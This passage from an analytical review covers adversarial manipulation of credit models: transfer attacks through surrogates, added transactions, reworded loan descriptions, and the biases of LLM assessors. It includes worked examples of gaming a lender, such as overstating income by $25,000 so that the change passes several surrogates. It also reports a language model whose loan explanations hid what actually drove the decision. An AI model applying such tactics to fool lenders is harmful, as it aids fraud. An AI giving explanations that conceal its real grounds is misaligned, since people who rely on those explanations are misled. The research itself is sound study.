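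*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a less obvious reason why changes that fool one model often fool another. Models also learn brittle patterns, which predict the outcome in the data but which a tiny change can reverse. Because these patterns come from the data, separately trained models tend to learn the same ones. In the study's image experiments, the types of model that learned best from brittle patterns were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for another model.

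Suppose that at one lender, borrowers who asked for exactly $10,000 defaulted slightly more often than those who asked for $9,900. Two models trained on this lender's loans could both score the smaller request higher, so asking for $100 less would work on both. The same change would probably do nothing at a lender whose borrowers showed no such pattern. If much of the transfer in experiments comes from brittle patterns like this, results from a single lender's data will overstate how well changes transfer to other lenders.

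*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the decision boundaries of different models, where the predicted class changes, lie close together. It also estimated that successful alterations of an input fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. This gives an attacker many independent directions to try. A loan applicant has far fewer, since Simonetto and colleagues count only nine of the 28 LCLD features as mutable. Shared weaknesses are common but not guaranteed, as Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which nothing transfers.

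*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) finds that transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is. Attacks tended to transfer better from simpler surrogates, so an outsider doesn't necessarily need a model as sophisticated as the lender's.

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) provides the most discouraging evidence for an outsider. It tested about 13,000 attacks on image classifiers, varying the source of the training data, the type of model, and the balance between the classes. Attacks generally failed to transfer when the surrogate's conditions differed from the target's. An outsider's surrogate would usually differ from a lender's model in all three. For example, a fifth of LCLD borrowers defaulted, but a bank that lends only to people with excellent records would see far fewer defaults.

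### Transfer between models of Lending Club loans

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed transfer results for credit data in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They prepared nine models for LCLD. For each model, they used CAA to alter defaulted loans until the model classified them as good, then tested the altered loans on the other eight. The table shows the robust accuracy of four targets, meaning the percentage of defaulted loans that each target still classified correctly. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

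| Surrogate | XGBoost | Random forest | TabTransformer | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 66.0 |
| VIME | 10.2 | 6.5 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
| RLN | 11.8 | 7.8 | 14.1 | 63.7 |
| TabNet | 24.2 | 28.1 | 52.1 | 65.1 |
| TabTransformer | 29.1 | 21.3 | – | 59.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | 32.7 | 30.8 | 50.2 | 65.0 |
| TabICL | 36.8 | 34.8 | 56.1 | 65.0 |
| Random forest | 42.1 | – | 53.1 | 63.8 |
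| XGBoost | – | 39.2 | 51.1 | 63.8 |
| STG | 58.5 | 55.4 | 59.4 | – |
| Direct attack on the target | 10.3 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 52.6 |

VIME, RLN, TabNet, TabTransformer and STG are neural networks designed for tables. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are tabular foundation models, which work differently and are explained in the next part.

The attack's success depended heavily on the surrogate. With VIME, the attack was as strong as a direct attack on XGBoost, and about 85 percent of the defaulters XGBoost would otherwise have caught got through. With a random forest, 38 percent did, and with STG, only 14 percent. Outsiders cannot compare surrogates like this because they have no target to test them on. If they picked one of the eight surrogates at random, the average result, 30.7 percent robust accuracy, would be a better guide to what to expect than the best result.

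Much of the difference comes from how easy the surrogate is to fool. CAA returns the original loan when it fails, so attacking a resistant surrogate yields few altered loans to try on another model. STG's own accuracy fell by only 13.4 percentage points, from 66.0 to 52.6, and XGBoost's then fell by 9.4, which is 70 percent as much. For all eight surrogates, the fall in XGBoost's accuracy was between 60 and 90 percent of the fall in the surrogate's own. STG was a poor surrogate mainly because CAA found few changes that worked on it. An outsider would notice this and could switch to another surrogate, but they could not observe what share of the successful changes carry over to the target model.

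As a target, STG kept an accuracy of 59.8 to 65.1 percent with every surrogate. This fits Demontis and colleagues' first factor, since STG also resisted the direct attack better than the other models. Before any attack, it caught almost as many defaulters as XGBoost. A lender could therefore use a model like STG without any visible sign, and an outsider whose plan worked on eight other models would still fail against it nearly every time.

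The random forest, by contrast, was more vulnerable to changes planned on a substitute. It still classified 27.5 percent of defaulted loans correctly under the direct attack, but only 6.5 percent when the changes were planned on VIME. CAPGD cannot attack a forest directly because trees have no gradient, so CAA can use only the MOEVA search. Planning on a neural network such as VIME avoids this problem. A lender that tested its forest only with the direct attack would greatly overestimate its safety.

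Djilani and colleagues repeated the experiment on phishing links and hospital records, where the attacks transferred less well. The best surrogate reduced XGBoost from 97.4 to 46.6 percent on phishing links and from 80.4 to 56.7 percent on hospital records. Credit data may be easier to attack because credit models are poor at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. Many defaulters are probably already close to the decision boundary, so a modest change is enough to move them across it. VIME, the best surrogate against XGBoost on loans, was only sixth of eight on phishing links. Simonetto and colleagues likewise found no type of network that was reliably the best surrogate.

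The figures are also less precise than they look. When XGBoost was the target, repeated runs differed by about a percentage point or less, but only the attack's random choices changed between runs. The researchers didn't retrain the surrogates, although each new outsider would have to train their own.

An earlier test on loan decisions found more transfer to a tree model. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) searched for changes that would reverse a neural network's decision, to show customers what they could do differently. On average, 86.1 percent of the changes also reversed a random forest's decision, and for 95.2 percent of customers, at least one change worked on both models. But the two models were trained on the same data, and the test counted only customers for whom they had initially made the same decision.

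### Foundation models and partial knowledge of the data

A tabular foundation model has already learned from huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a set of labelled examples, called the context, it predicts the class of a new record without further training, which makes it a convenient substitute model. In Djilani and colleagues' study, TabPFNv2 and TabICL needed only a context of up to 10,000 loans, while the other neural networks and the tree models went through 100 rounds of tuning.

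On LCLD, both foundation models were better surrogates for attacking XGBoost than the random forest or STG, but worse than the other four neural networks. They would suit somebody with a modest dataset and little expertise, but are less attractive to a fraud group with the resources to train several models properly.

Djilani and colleagues also tested how much the attacker needs to know about the target's data. In these tests, the surrogate and the target were the same kind of foundation model and differed only in their contexts. The figures are again robust accuracies on defaulted LCLD loans.

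| Loans in the surrogate's context | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| A tenth of the target's context | 46.0 | 43.4 |
| 10,000 loans from the same full training set | 32.6 | 27.9 |
| The target's exact context | 9.2 | 10.1 |

With the exact context, the surrogate and the target are the same model, so the last row shows a direct attack. The row above it is closest to the case of an outsider who has old loans from the right lender but not the ones the lender used. For TabPFNv2, the attack lowered accuracy by 50.4 percentage points with the exact context and by 27.0 with another set of 10,000 loans, although the lender, the features and the type of model were the same.

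A larger set of other loans was more useful than a small set of the target's own. This is encouraging for outsiders, who are more likely to find a large public dataset than to obtain part of a lender's files. The difference is uncertain, though, because the results varied by 6 to 12 percentage points in three of the four cases with partial knowledge. According to the paper's text, loans from the same distribution were more effective on LCLD than the exact context, but its figures show the reverse.

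Simonetto and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion for lenders. In their tests, networks trained normally on LCLD were vulnerable to every transfer attack, even when the attacker had none of the loans used to train the target. But no transfer attack worked on botnet traffic, even when the attacker had the full training set. Access to data is therefore not enough if the target's constraints allow the attacker few changes.

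### Supporting evidence from card fraud

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that detect fraudulent card payments. In *Foe for Fraud*, they altered fraudulent payments until a logistic regression classified them as genuine. They then ran the 36 successful cases through a random forest, which also classified 34 of them as genuine.

This 94 percent success rate is weak evidence of what an outsider could do. Both models were trained on the same two days of European card transactions. The attack shifted every feature by 2.2 units, and 28 of the 30 features were anonymous mixtures of the original data that no cardholder could set directly. In one example, the payment fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and all 28 mixtures shifted by 2.2, which was more than the original value of most of them.

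*Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* tested eight models on two real datasets, using changes planned on surrogates. The six models trained on labelled examples of fraud largely lost the ability to recognise it. The attack had less effect on the two unsupervised models, which were trained without labels. This would be expected if transfer depends on the surrogate and the target learning the same patterns. It also suggests that a lender's separate fraud model could stop an application planned only against the credit model.

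### What carries over to a real lender

The experiments all make the outsider's task easier than it would be in practice. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) states the usual assumption that the attacker's data contain the same features, in the same order, as the target's training data. Simonetto and colleagues suggest that their attacker with separate data could represent someone using one bank's public loan data to attack another bank's model, but both sets of loans in their experiment came from Lending Club.

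A different lender may not use the features that raise an applicant's score on the surrogate. If a surrogate trained on Lending Club loans gives 10 points for the right loan purpose but the real lender doesn't ask about purpose, changing it won't improve the applicant's real score. The outsider also needs a complete record before the surrogate can score anyone. The experiments start from genuine loans with every value filled in, including values set by Lending Club, such as the interest rate. A new applicant doesn't know the rate until the lender makes an offer, so the outsider would have to guess some of the surrogate's inputs as well as its weights.

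The population differs too, because LCLD contains only loans that Lending Club granted. The surrogate therefore has no direct data on applicants the lender would otherwise refuse, who have the strongest reason to manipulate their scores. Even a surrogate with perfect weights would not reveal the cutoff. If the lender in the 640-point example had quietly raised its cutoff to 670, an applicant who gained exactly 20 points would still be refused.

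Djilani and colleagues' limit on the size of the changes, a total distance of 0.5, was also generous. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can move one feature by half its range, or four features by a quarter each. For income, half the range could be millions of dollars. In direct attacks on the two foundation models, varying the limit between 0.25 and 1 made little difference on LCLD. But 0.25 is still large, and the transfer table has no results for changes small enough for an underwriter to be likely to believe.

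It is also harder to tell how much the surrogate contributed when the changes are large. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared changes planned on a surrogate with random changes under the same size limit. On one network traffic dataset with a small limit, the share of TabICL's decisions that flipped was 35 percentage points higher with planned changes than with random ones. When the limit was ten times larger, the difference was less than one point. For XGBoost on another dataset, however, planned changes flipped 64.7 percent of decisions at the larger limit, and random ones flipped 26.1 percent. The researchers had trained their surrogates to copy the target's own answers, which an outsider cannot do. Djilani and colleagues did not test random changes for comparison, so part of the fall from 67.9 to 10.2 percent might have happened without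 a surrogate.

However, random changes are unlikely to help a real applicant much. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, random noise in the mutable features made all three models predict more defaults overall, while the gradient attacks reduced the number. For logistic regression, the one-step gradient attack cut predicted defaults from about 17,200 to 15,900. An applicant has to know which features to change and in which direction, and a surrogate should provide that information.

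The obvious test would be to train a surrogate on one lender's loans and try its changes on another lender's model, using only the features both record. None of the credit studies here does this or tests transfer between countries or feature sets. The survey by Zeng and colleagues lists transfer among the threats to proprietary financial models, but its examples are trading agents and fraud detection. A contest against hidden bank models comes closest to a realistic test, but it used transaction histories instead of application data.

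Until someone runs such a test, the LCLD table is best read as an estimate of what an outsider could achieve with unusually good data. Results at a different lender would probably be worse, though no one knows by how much, for the reasons above and because the attack already lost much of its strength when only the sample of loans changed. Some relationships, such as the link between heavy card use and default, hold at many lenders and should carry over. But most applicants can learn from public guidance that heavy card use lowers their scores. A surrogate could mainly add an estimate of how large a change is needed, which is the part most likely to differ between lenders.

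An outsider can reduce the risk by planning on several surrogates. Suppose three of them give the 640-point applicant 2, 1.25 and 0.8 points for every $1,000 of income, so that the applicant appears to need $10,000, $16,000 or $25,000 more. Only the largest increase works on all three, and only that increase passes the hidden model, with 665 points. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) recommends a related method for organisations estimating their own exposure. Because trying every possible attack is impractical, the organisation tests the target using some surrogates that resemble it closely and others that don't. A lender can check which of these attacks succeed on its real model, but an outsider can only choose the most cautious plan, which here means overstating income by $25,000 instead of the $10,000 the first surrogate indicated.

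## Attacks on models that read transaction histories and loan descriptions

The experiments so far used loan records that are single rows with fixed columns. Some lenders also score a customer's card and account transactions, and some online lenders have used text written by the borrower. Customers create this data themselves, so they can influence it more directly than a credit bureau file. The contest against hidden bank models also used transaction data.

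### How a model scores a transaction history

Banks usually summarise transactions before scoring them. Their staff calculate counts, totals (such as grocery spending over three months) and times since the last event, and a model such as gradient boosting turns the resulting table into a score. Burakov (2026) points out in *EventGPT* that building this table takes business knowledge and that a bank has to repeat the work for every new data source.

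Several banks have instead trained transformers on the transactions themselves. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes nuFormer, a model at the online bank Nubank. It turns each transaction into a short series of tokens, the units that a transformer processes. A $45 supermarket purchase on Tuesday, 3 March becomes one token for money going out, one for the range that the amount falls in, three for the month, day and weekday, and several for the words in the description. Nubank first trains the model to predict the next token in millions of customers' histories, then trains it on records of who defaulted, together with conventional features. This improved the AUC by 1.25 percent in relative terms, and the bank now uses the model for all customers in one of its markets.

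Revolut, another online bank, has built a similar model. *PRAGMA* (2026), the paper that presents it, lists credit scoring among the model's uses. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on lending to businesses, Revolut trained the model on 24 billion events from 26 million users.

The way a model encodes transactions affects which changes it can detect. nuFormer sorts amounts into only 21 ranges, so spending $46 instead of $45 would probably make no difference to the score. Shopping somewhere else would change the transaction's description.

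### What an account holder can alter

A customer can add transactions but cannot delete or edit old ones. Suppose 60 of a customer's 300 transactions are cash withdrawals, and the model treats frequent withdrawals as a bad sign. Changing ten of the withdrawals to supermarket payments would reduce the share of withdrawals from 20 to 16.7 percent, but the customer can only add ten supermarket payments, which reduces it to 19.4 percent. Old transactions eventually stop counting in models that read a limited number of recent events, such as EventGPT.

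Customers can choose where to shop but not the merchant category code, which labels the type of business, and they can't receive a salary unless somebody pays it. Small purchases may not make up for a bad record either. *TRUST-SCF* (2026) describes a score for supply chain finance in which promptly repaying amounts that are small relative to the credit limit may not fully offset earlier late repayments of large ones. In Kenya, where lenders score mobile-money records, some borrowers have left their history behind by changing the SIM cards that identify them (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, *Risk, Data, Alignment*, 2026).

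### Adding a few transactions

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) tested attacks that only add transactions to the end of a history. The target model was a recurrent network, which reads transactions in order and keeps a running summary. They trained it on 65 percent of each dataset and trained a surrogate on the rest, so the attacker had records from the same source but none of the target's training records.

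The strongest attack on the researchers' credit default data added six random transactions, then used the surrogate's gradient to replace them with types of purchase that increased the surrogate's error. The target's accuracy fell from 86 to 44 percent. When the researchers used different types of network for the target and the surrogate, accuracy fell less, from 88 to 64 percent.

The 44 percent figure is hard to interpret. The paper's text defines the measure as the share of clients the model still classifies correctly, but its formula counts clients whose predicted class stayed the same, which would make the starting value 100 percent instead of 86. Under either definition, good clients whom the attack turned into apparent defaulters also lower the figure.

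The added transactions were also easy to spot, because the attack kept choosing from a few types of purchase. A detector that the researchers trained on genuine and altered histories identified them with 100 percent accuracy on the default data. An attack that drew replacements from a model of normal spending hid its changes better. The detector was right only 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But this attack rewrote past transactions, and it reduced the target's accuracy only to 78 percent. When the researchers restricted it to adding transactions to the end of a history, the detector was right 98.8 percent of the time.

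### A contest against hidden models

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) reports a contest in which some teams attacked credit models and others defended them. The organisers released a new dataset, Default, in which every client has at least 300 transactions and 4 percent of clients defaulted on a loan. Each transaction has a merchant category, an amount, a currency and a time.

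Attackers received clients' transaction histories and returned altered versions. They could change at most ten transactions per client, and every amount had to be within the usual range for its merchant category. The published rules don't restrict changes to recent transactions, so attackers could apparently alter older ones too. Their score was how much the model's ROC AUC fell.

In the opening phase, attackers had full access to a GRU, a type of recurrent network, which the organisers had trained on 50,000 other clients. The organisers' own simple attack, which copied ten transactions from a typical client of the opposite class, left the AUC at about 0.69. The 58 participants made 649 submissions, and within about two weeks the best had reduced the AUC to about 0.25. This is lower than the 0.31 that would result from exactly reversing a ranking with an AUC of 0.69. The participants did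 this without being told which of the attacked clients had defaulted.

The organisers then chose the ten best attackers and ten best defenders, who each entered two solutions. The defenders submitted new models, and the attackers submitted altered histories without seeing those models. The AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average, and hardly at all for some pairs. Attacks that worked on one model tended to work on others. A second round gave similar results.

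The attackers still had better data than most outsiders would. They could train surrogates on 7,080 clients with known loan outcomes from the same dataset, using the same features available to the hidden models. The best attack tried 10,000 changes at each step and kept the best 100. It scored them with either the GRU from the opening phase or a collection of 100 boosted-tree models. Each tree model was much worse at predicting default than the GRU, but this did not seem to weaken the attack.

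### Transferred changes compared with random ones

Zaytsev and colleagues also tested selected attacks on six models from the leading teams:

- The GRU is the network from the opening phase.
- The averaged GRU scores nine random samples of a client's transactions and averages the results.
- The single boosted model uses 400 summary features, mostly averages and totals for individual merchant categories.
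- The pair of boosted models combines it with another model that uses the same features.
- The group of five adds three boosted models that ignore every feature the attacks could change.
- The filtered model first removes transactions that a separate classifier considers suspicious.

The table shows ROC AUC after up to ten changes per client. An asterisk marks a target that appears to include the surrogate, based on the paper's descriptions.

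| Target | No attack | Random changes | Planned on the GRU | Planned on the single boosted model | Attack winner's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396* | 0.692 | 0.688 |
| Averaged GRU | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705* | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Single boosted model | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378* | 0.604 |
| Pair of boosted models | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.425* | 0.701 |
| Group of five | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.535* | 0.725 |
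| Filtered model | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.751 |

Changes planned using one type of model worked barely better than random changes against another type. Changes planned using the GRU lowered the single boosted model's AUC by 0.023, while random changes lowered it by 0.015. The difference of 0.008 may be due to chance, since random changes raised the averaged GRU's AUC by 0.006.

The large drops among the boosted models are poor evidence of transfer, because the pair and the group of five both contain the single model used to plan the changes. The winner's attack, which used a varied ensemble of boosted models, is a better guide to what an outsider could do. It reduced the average AUC of the six targets from 0.734 to 0.697, while random changes reduced it to 0.729. Most of the attack's effect came from the single boosted model, whose AUC fell by 0.138.

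Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that boosted trees resist attacks better, especially when combined and filtered. The table supports this for the combinations and the filter, but a single boosted model was no safer than the GRU. Its performance collapsed under an attack planned using the same model, and it fell far more than the GRU's under the winner's attack, presumably because the winner had also used boosted trees.

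The filtered model held up best, with an AUC of at least 0.715 in every test. It did almost as well on a second dataset, which records whether clients left their bank. Five changes planned on the single boosted model reduced the filtered model's AUC from 0.799 to 0.776, while the single model's fell from 0.823 to 0.338. The averaged GRU did worse on these data, falling from 0.764 to 0.593 when the changes were planned on the GRU. However, the researchers had trained the filter on some of the contest's attacks, so a different kind of change might get past it.

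A lender could also use only features that an attacker can't change. When the researchers tried this, the AUC without any attack was 0.688 on one half of the test data and 0.631 on the other, compared with 0.742 and 0.728 for the single boosted model.

### Whether hiding the model protects it

The paper concludes that financial models are vulnerable even when attackers can't see them, and that concealing the model is the most effective defence. These conclusions can both be true despite the apparent conflict, because an average fall of 0.05 is real damage for a lender whose model starts at about 0.7. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger.

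The headline comparison, a fall of 0.44 with full access and 0.05 without, exaggerates how much concealment helps, because the full-access attack was on an unprotected GRU, whereas the hidden models came from the ten best defence teams. Later tests separate the effect of concealment from that of the defences. Changes planned on the unprotected GRU reduced its AUC to 0.396, while the winner's attack reduced it only to 0.688. For the single boosted model, the corresponding figures were 0.378 and 0.604. Concealment therefore helped both models substantially, but it helped the boosted model less because the attacker had guessed its type.

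An attacker could easily guess the type of model at many lenders, since boosted trees on summary features are a common design. In additional experiments in the paper, ten changes could lower the AUC by 0.4 when the surrogate closely resembled the target, but when the two had different designs, the changes lowered it about as much as random ones did. A lender also can't be certain that its model will stay secret, and the contest suggests that the lender would have about two weeks to react to a leak.

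### What an average AUC hides

These figures don't show how likely one applicant is to succeed. ROC AUC compares every defaulter with every repayer:

AUC = pairs in which the model ranks the defaulter as riskier ÷ (defaulters × repayers).

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 clients default, the same share as in the contest. This gives 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so a fall of 0.05 means that 1,920 pairs have changed order. Two defaulters could have moved from the riskiest end of the list to the safest, or all 40 could each have overtaken 48 repayers. The first change easily gets two people loans they would otherwise have been refused, while the second benefits only defaulters who were already near the cutoff.

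AUC can also stay the same while decisions change. If every applicant gained 20 points, their ranking would not change, but everyone with 640 to 659 points would reach a cutoff of 660. The contest also rewarded attacks that made good clients look risky. Zaytsev and colleagues measured only AUC, not how many refused clients an attack gets past the cutoff, which is what an applicant would need to know.

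### Rewording a loan description

Borrowers on some peer-to-peer platforms, where individuals lend to each other, could explain in their own words why they wanted a loan. Prosper allowed up to 4,000 characters but no longer uses these descriptions. Borrowers can rewrite all of this text for free, which they can't do with a transaction history, and no formula links one word to another.

In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) took BERT, a transformer already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and trained it further on loan descriptions to separate Lending Club borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. The resulting model gives each description a risk score.

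Models that read loan descriptions can react to wording that has nothing to do with risk. In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, Schwab and Kriebel (2026) found that small changes to peer-to-peer loan descriptions could substantially alter the predictions, even though the descriptions kept their meaning. Such a change might replace "I want to pay off my credit cards" with "I would like to repay my credit cards". The altered descriptions are adversarial examples in the strict sense because the borrower's circumstances are the same.

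Schwab and Kriebel tested two remedies. Adversarial training, which adds altered descriptions with the correct outcomes to the training data, made the models more robust without making their predictions worse. Topic modelling replaces the text with a summary of its subjects, such as "mostly debt consolidation, partly medical bills". This was more stable, as one would expect, because rewording a sentence seldom changes its subject. In their economic analysis, robust models priced loans more accurately and left both borrowers and lenders better off.

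An outsider would need a surrogate model to search for the most effective wording. But a borrower can also ask a chatbot to improve the description without knowing anything about the lender's model. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Prosper loan requests from 2007 and 2008. They asked a version of ChatGPT to make each description clearer and more compelling, and to make the borrower sound trustworthy.

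The new descriptions were 18 percent longer on average and had far fewer mistakes. They also used more long words, and by a standard readability formula, readers would need 15.7 years of education to understand them, up from 10.6. Human raters still preferred them, and their average willingness to lend rose by 1.45 points from 4.5 on a ten-point scale.

Cong and colleagues then scored the rewritten requests with a model that read both the description and the borrower's financial data. They had trained it on the original text.

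| | Original text | Rewritten text | Rewritten text, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.750 |
| False positive rate | 6.8% | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| Lender's return on investment | 23.9% | 14.5% | 20.6% |

A false positive here is a loan that the model accepts but that ends in default. The false positive rate more than doubled while the AUC fell by less than 0.01, so a lender who monitored only AUC would have missed most of the damage. However, the reported rates may not be the share of defaulted loans that the model accepted, because the paper divides by the number of "positive cases" instead of the usual total number of defaulted loans.

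Rewriting the loan descriptions removed nearly all their useful information. A model that used only financial data earned a return of 14.4 percent, almost the same as the model that read the rewritten descriptions. Cong and colleagues suggest that the descriptions lost information because they became more alike. Retraining recovered much of the lost return, partly by giving more weight to financial data.

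Rewriting loan descriptions could have raised approval rates by up to 6.5 percentage points for some groups of borrowers. But if the lender then retrained its model, most borrowers' estimated chances of funding would be lower than with their original text and the original model. Rewriting would have harmed lenders less if the decisions had been made by the people who chose Prosper loans at the time. A model that imitated those people's decisions had a false positive rate of 16.2 percent on the original text and 19.8 percent on the rewritten text.

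Lenders can avoid some of these attacks by using text that the applicant doesn't write. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) uses loan officers' reports on borrowers' character, willingness to repay, assets and debts. An applicant can still try to influence the report by impressing the officer.

### Language models as credit assessors

A lender can also give the whole application to a general-purpose language model and ask for a decision. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tests models that receive an applicant's profile as text and output "Y" if the person is likely to repay or "N" if not. The applicant may have written part of the profile, but the lender writes the surrounding instructions, known as the prompt.

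Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, measured how seven language models responded to details in 2,500 artificial loan applications. They produced two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as tone, and compared the approval rates. A formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for the larger Gemma 3 27B. Signs of good English raised approvals by 3.5 and 4.8 points for the same two models, and by 2.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

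The study reports no such effect for the other four models, from OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba and Anthropic. Tone or fluency may still have affected their decisions, since the automated method selected the details to test separately for each model and may not have included these. The study also left out any effect that a model regularly mentioned when explaining its decisions.

A lender reading the explanations would therefore probably miss the effects that the study did find. In one case, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model's explanation listed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a reason for refusal in one version and played down the same ratio in the other, without citing religion in either. Across all the applications, approval rates were 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions.

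All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, but changes in wording have affected newer ones too. *Brittlebench* (2026), a general test of how rewording affects language models, found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as freely downloadable models when individual words changed or the prompt contained extra context. It did not test credit decisions. Results on credit decisions are hard to compare across studies, and *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of 60 papers, calls for standardised assessment.

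Planning an attack on a surrogate could be easier when a lender uses a commercial language model, because anyone can pay to use the same model. An outsider who guessed which model it was could test different loan descriptions on it, but would still not know the lender's prompt. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) had a language model classify borrowers by risk and found that rewording the prompt could substantially change the answers, even when the borrower information and classification rules stayed the same.

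The prompt may also contain information the outsider lacks. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model predicted the outcomes of Lending Club loans more accurately when the prompt included a conventional model's prediction. An outsider trying to reproduce the decisions of a lender that used such a prompt would also need a surrogate for the conventional model.

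## Inferring a hidden rule from public guidance and other people's outcomes

Applicants who want a better credit decision rarely train a surrogate model. They are more likely to read advice, ask the lender why it refused them, or look at who else got a loan. Refusals and other people's outcomes have an advantage over a surrogate trained on another company's loans because they come from the lender that will make the decision. They still give only a rough idea of the lender's rule, and researchers disagree about whether lenders benefit from keeping applicants uncertain about it.

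### What applicants can learn without a model

Public guidance, such as the FDIC's list of what goes into bureau scores, tells applicants which features matter and usually whether each one raises or lowers a score, but not the features' weights or the lender's cutoff.

A refusal can be more informative if the lender has to explain it. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes the explanation duties in the European Union as of December 2025. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions. The Consumer Credit Directive gives them a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, and the AI Act adds a right to learn what role an AI system played in the decision.

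Courts have begun to define how much a company must explain about a credit score. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian consumer a contract because of a poor score from Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the score had been calculated, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that trade secrecy doesn't automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, went further and ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each piece of data had, and what the score would have been without it.

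An applicant can learn almost as much from an answer like that as from querying the model. Suppose the 640-point applicant uses 60 percent of their credit limit and learns that the score would be 700 without the card data. Dividing the 60-point difference by 60 percentage points gives the exact weight, a loss of one point per percentage point. This works because the invented model adds up points. In a more complex model, the effect of removing one feature depends on the rest of the file. Bauer and colleagues warn that a positive SHAP value for a feature doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score.

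Counterfactual explanations are easier to act on because they describe changes that would have altered the decision. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, an applicant with 640 points could have passed 700 by earning 60,000 instead of 40,000, or by using 30 percent of the credit limit instead of 85 percent. Fewer new accounts and a longer credit history would also have been enough. Applicants can use this information to raise their income or to lie about it. Bauer and colleagues expect some borrowers to improve the visible variables without changing the underlying risk. But many different changes could have reversed any one refusal, and the lender chooses which to show, so the applicant may not see the easiest one.

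Applicants can also pool what they learn. Bauer and colleagues note that what a scoring company tells one customer probably won't stay confidential for long. Schufa, the German credit bureau, gives consumers simplified explanations in an app and full details only to data protection authorities. It also uses only logistic regression and boosted trees, which Bauer and colleagues see as a way to avoid having to reveal more sophisticated models in court. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected data from volunteers to try to reverse-engineer the bureau's score.

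People can compare outcomes even when a lender explains nothing. If a friend who uses 30 percent of their credit limit gets a loan, and an otherwise similar colleague who uses 55 percent doesn't, the cutoff for people like them probably lies between those figures. Each further case can narrow the range, so brokers, who see many cases, have an advantage over applicants who know of only a few.

### Strategic classification with a hidden rule

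Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better decision. The lender first chooses a rule. Each applicant then changes their record if doing so wins approval and costs less than approval is worth to them. A lender that expects this can set a higher cutoff to compensate.

The standard theory assumes that applicants know the lender's rule, f. Ghalme and colleagues study the case where they don't. Each applicant sees the features of m other people and the decisions they received, uses them to form an estimate f̂ ("f-hat") of the rule, and responds to that estimate. The lender has chosen f to withstand applicants who know it, and hopes f̂ is close enough to f that it also withstands applicants who rely on the estimate.

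Let h(x) be the correct decision for applicant x, and let Δ_f̂(x) be the applicant's record after they respond to f̂. The lender's error is the probability of a wrong decision on the changed record:

err(f, f̂) = P(h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))).

The price of opacity is the extra error that results from applicants responding to a guess instead of the real rule:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule. If it is negative, secrecy helps.

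A small error in f̂ can have a large effect. Suppose applicants with 640 points or more will repay, and approval is worth the effort of gaining up to 20 points. The lender therefore sets the cutoff at 660. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone with 640 to 659 points moves up to 660, nobody below 640 makes the effort, and every decision is correct. Now suppose the lender hides the cutoff, and each score from 640 to 664 is held by 1 percent of applicants.

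| Applicants' guess at the cutoff | Scores that the guess misjudges | Good applicants who miss out | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 655 | 655–659 (5% of applicants) | 640–659 | 20 percentage points |
| 665 | 660–664 (5% of applicants) | 640–644 | 5 percentage points |

With a guess of 655, applicants who start at 640 to 654 raise their scores to 655, and those at 655 to 659 do nothing because they believe they already qualify. The lender refuses both groups. People who change their records do only what they think is necessary, so their scores cluster just above the cutoff they believe in, and even a slightly low guess leaves them all short. Guessing too high does less damage. Applicants at 640 to 644 give up, but those at 645 to 664 do more than they need to and get the loan.

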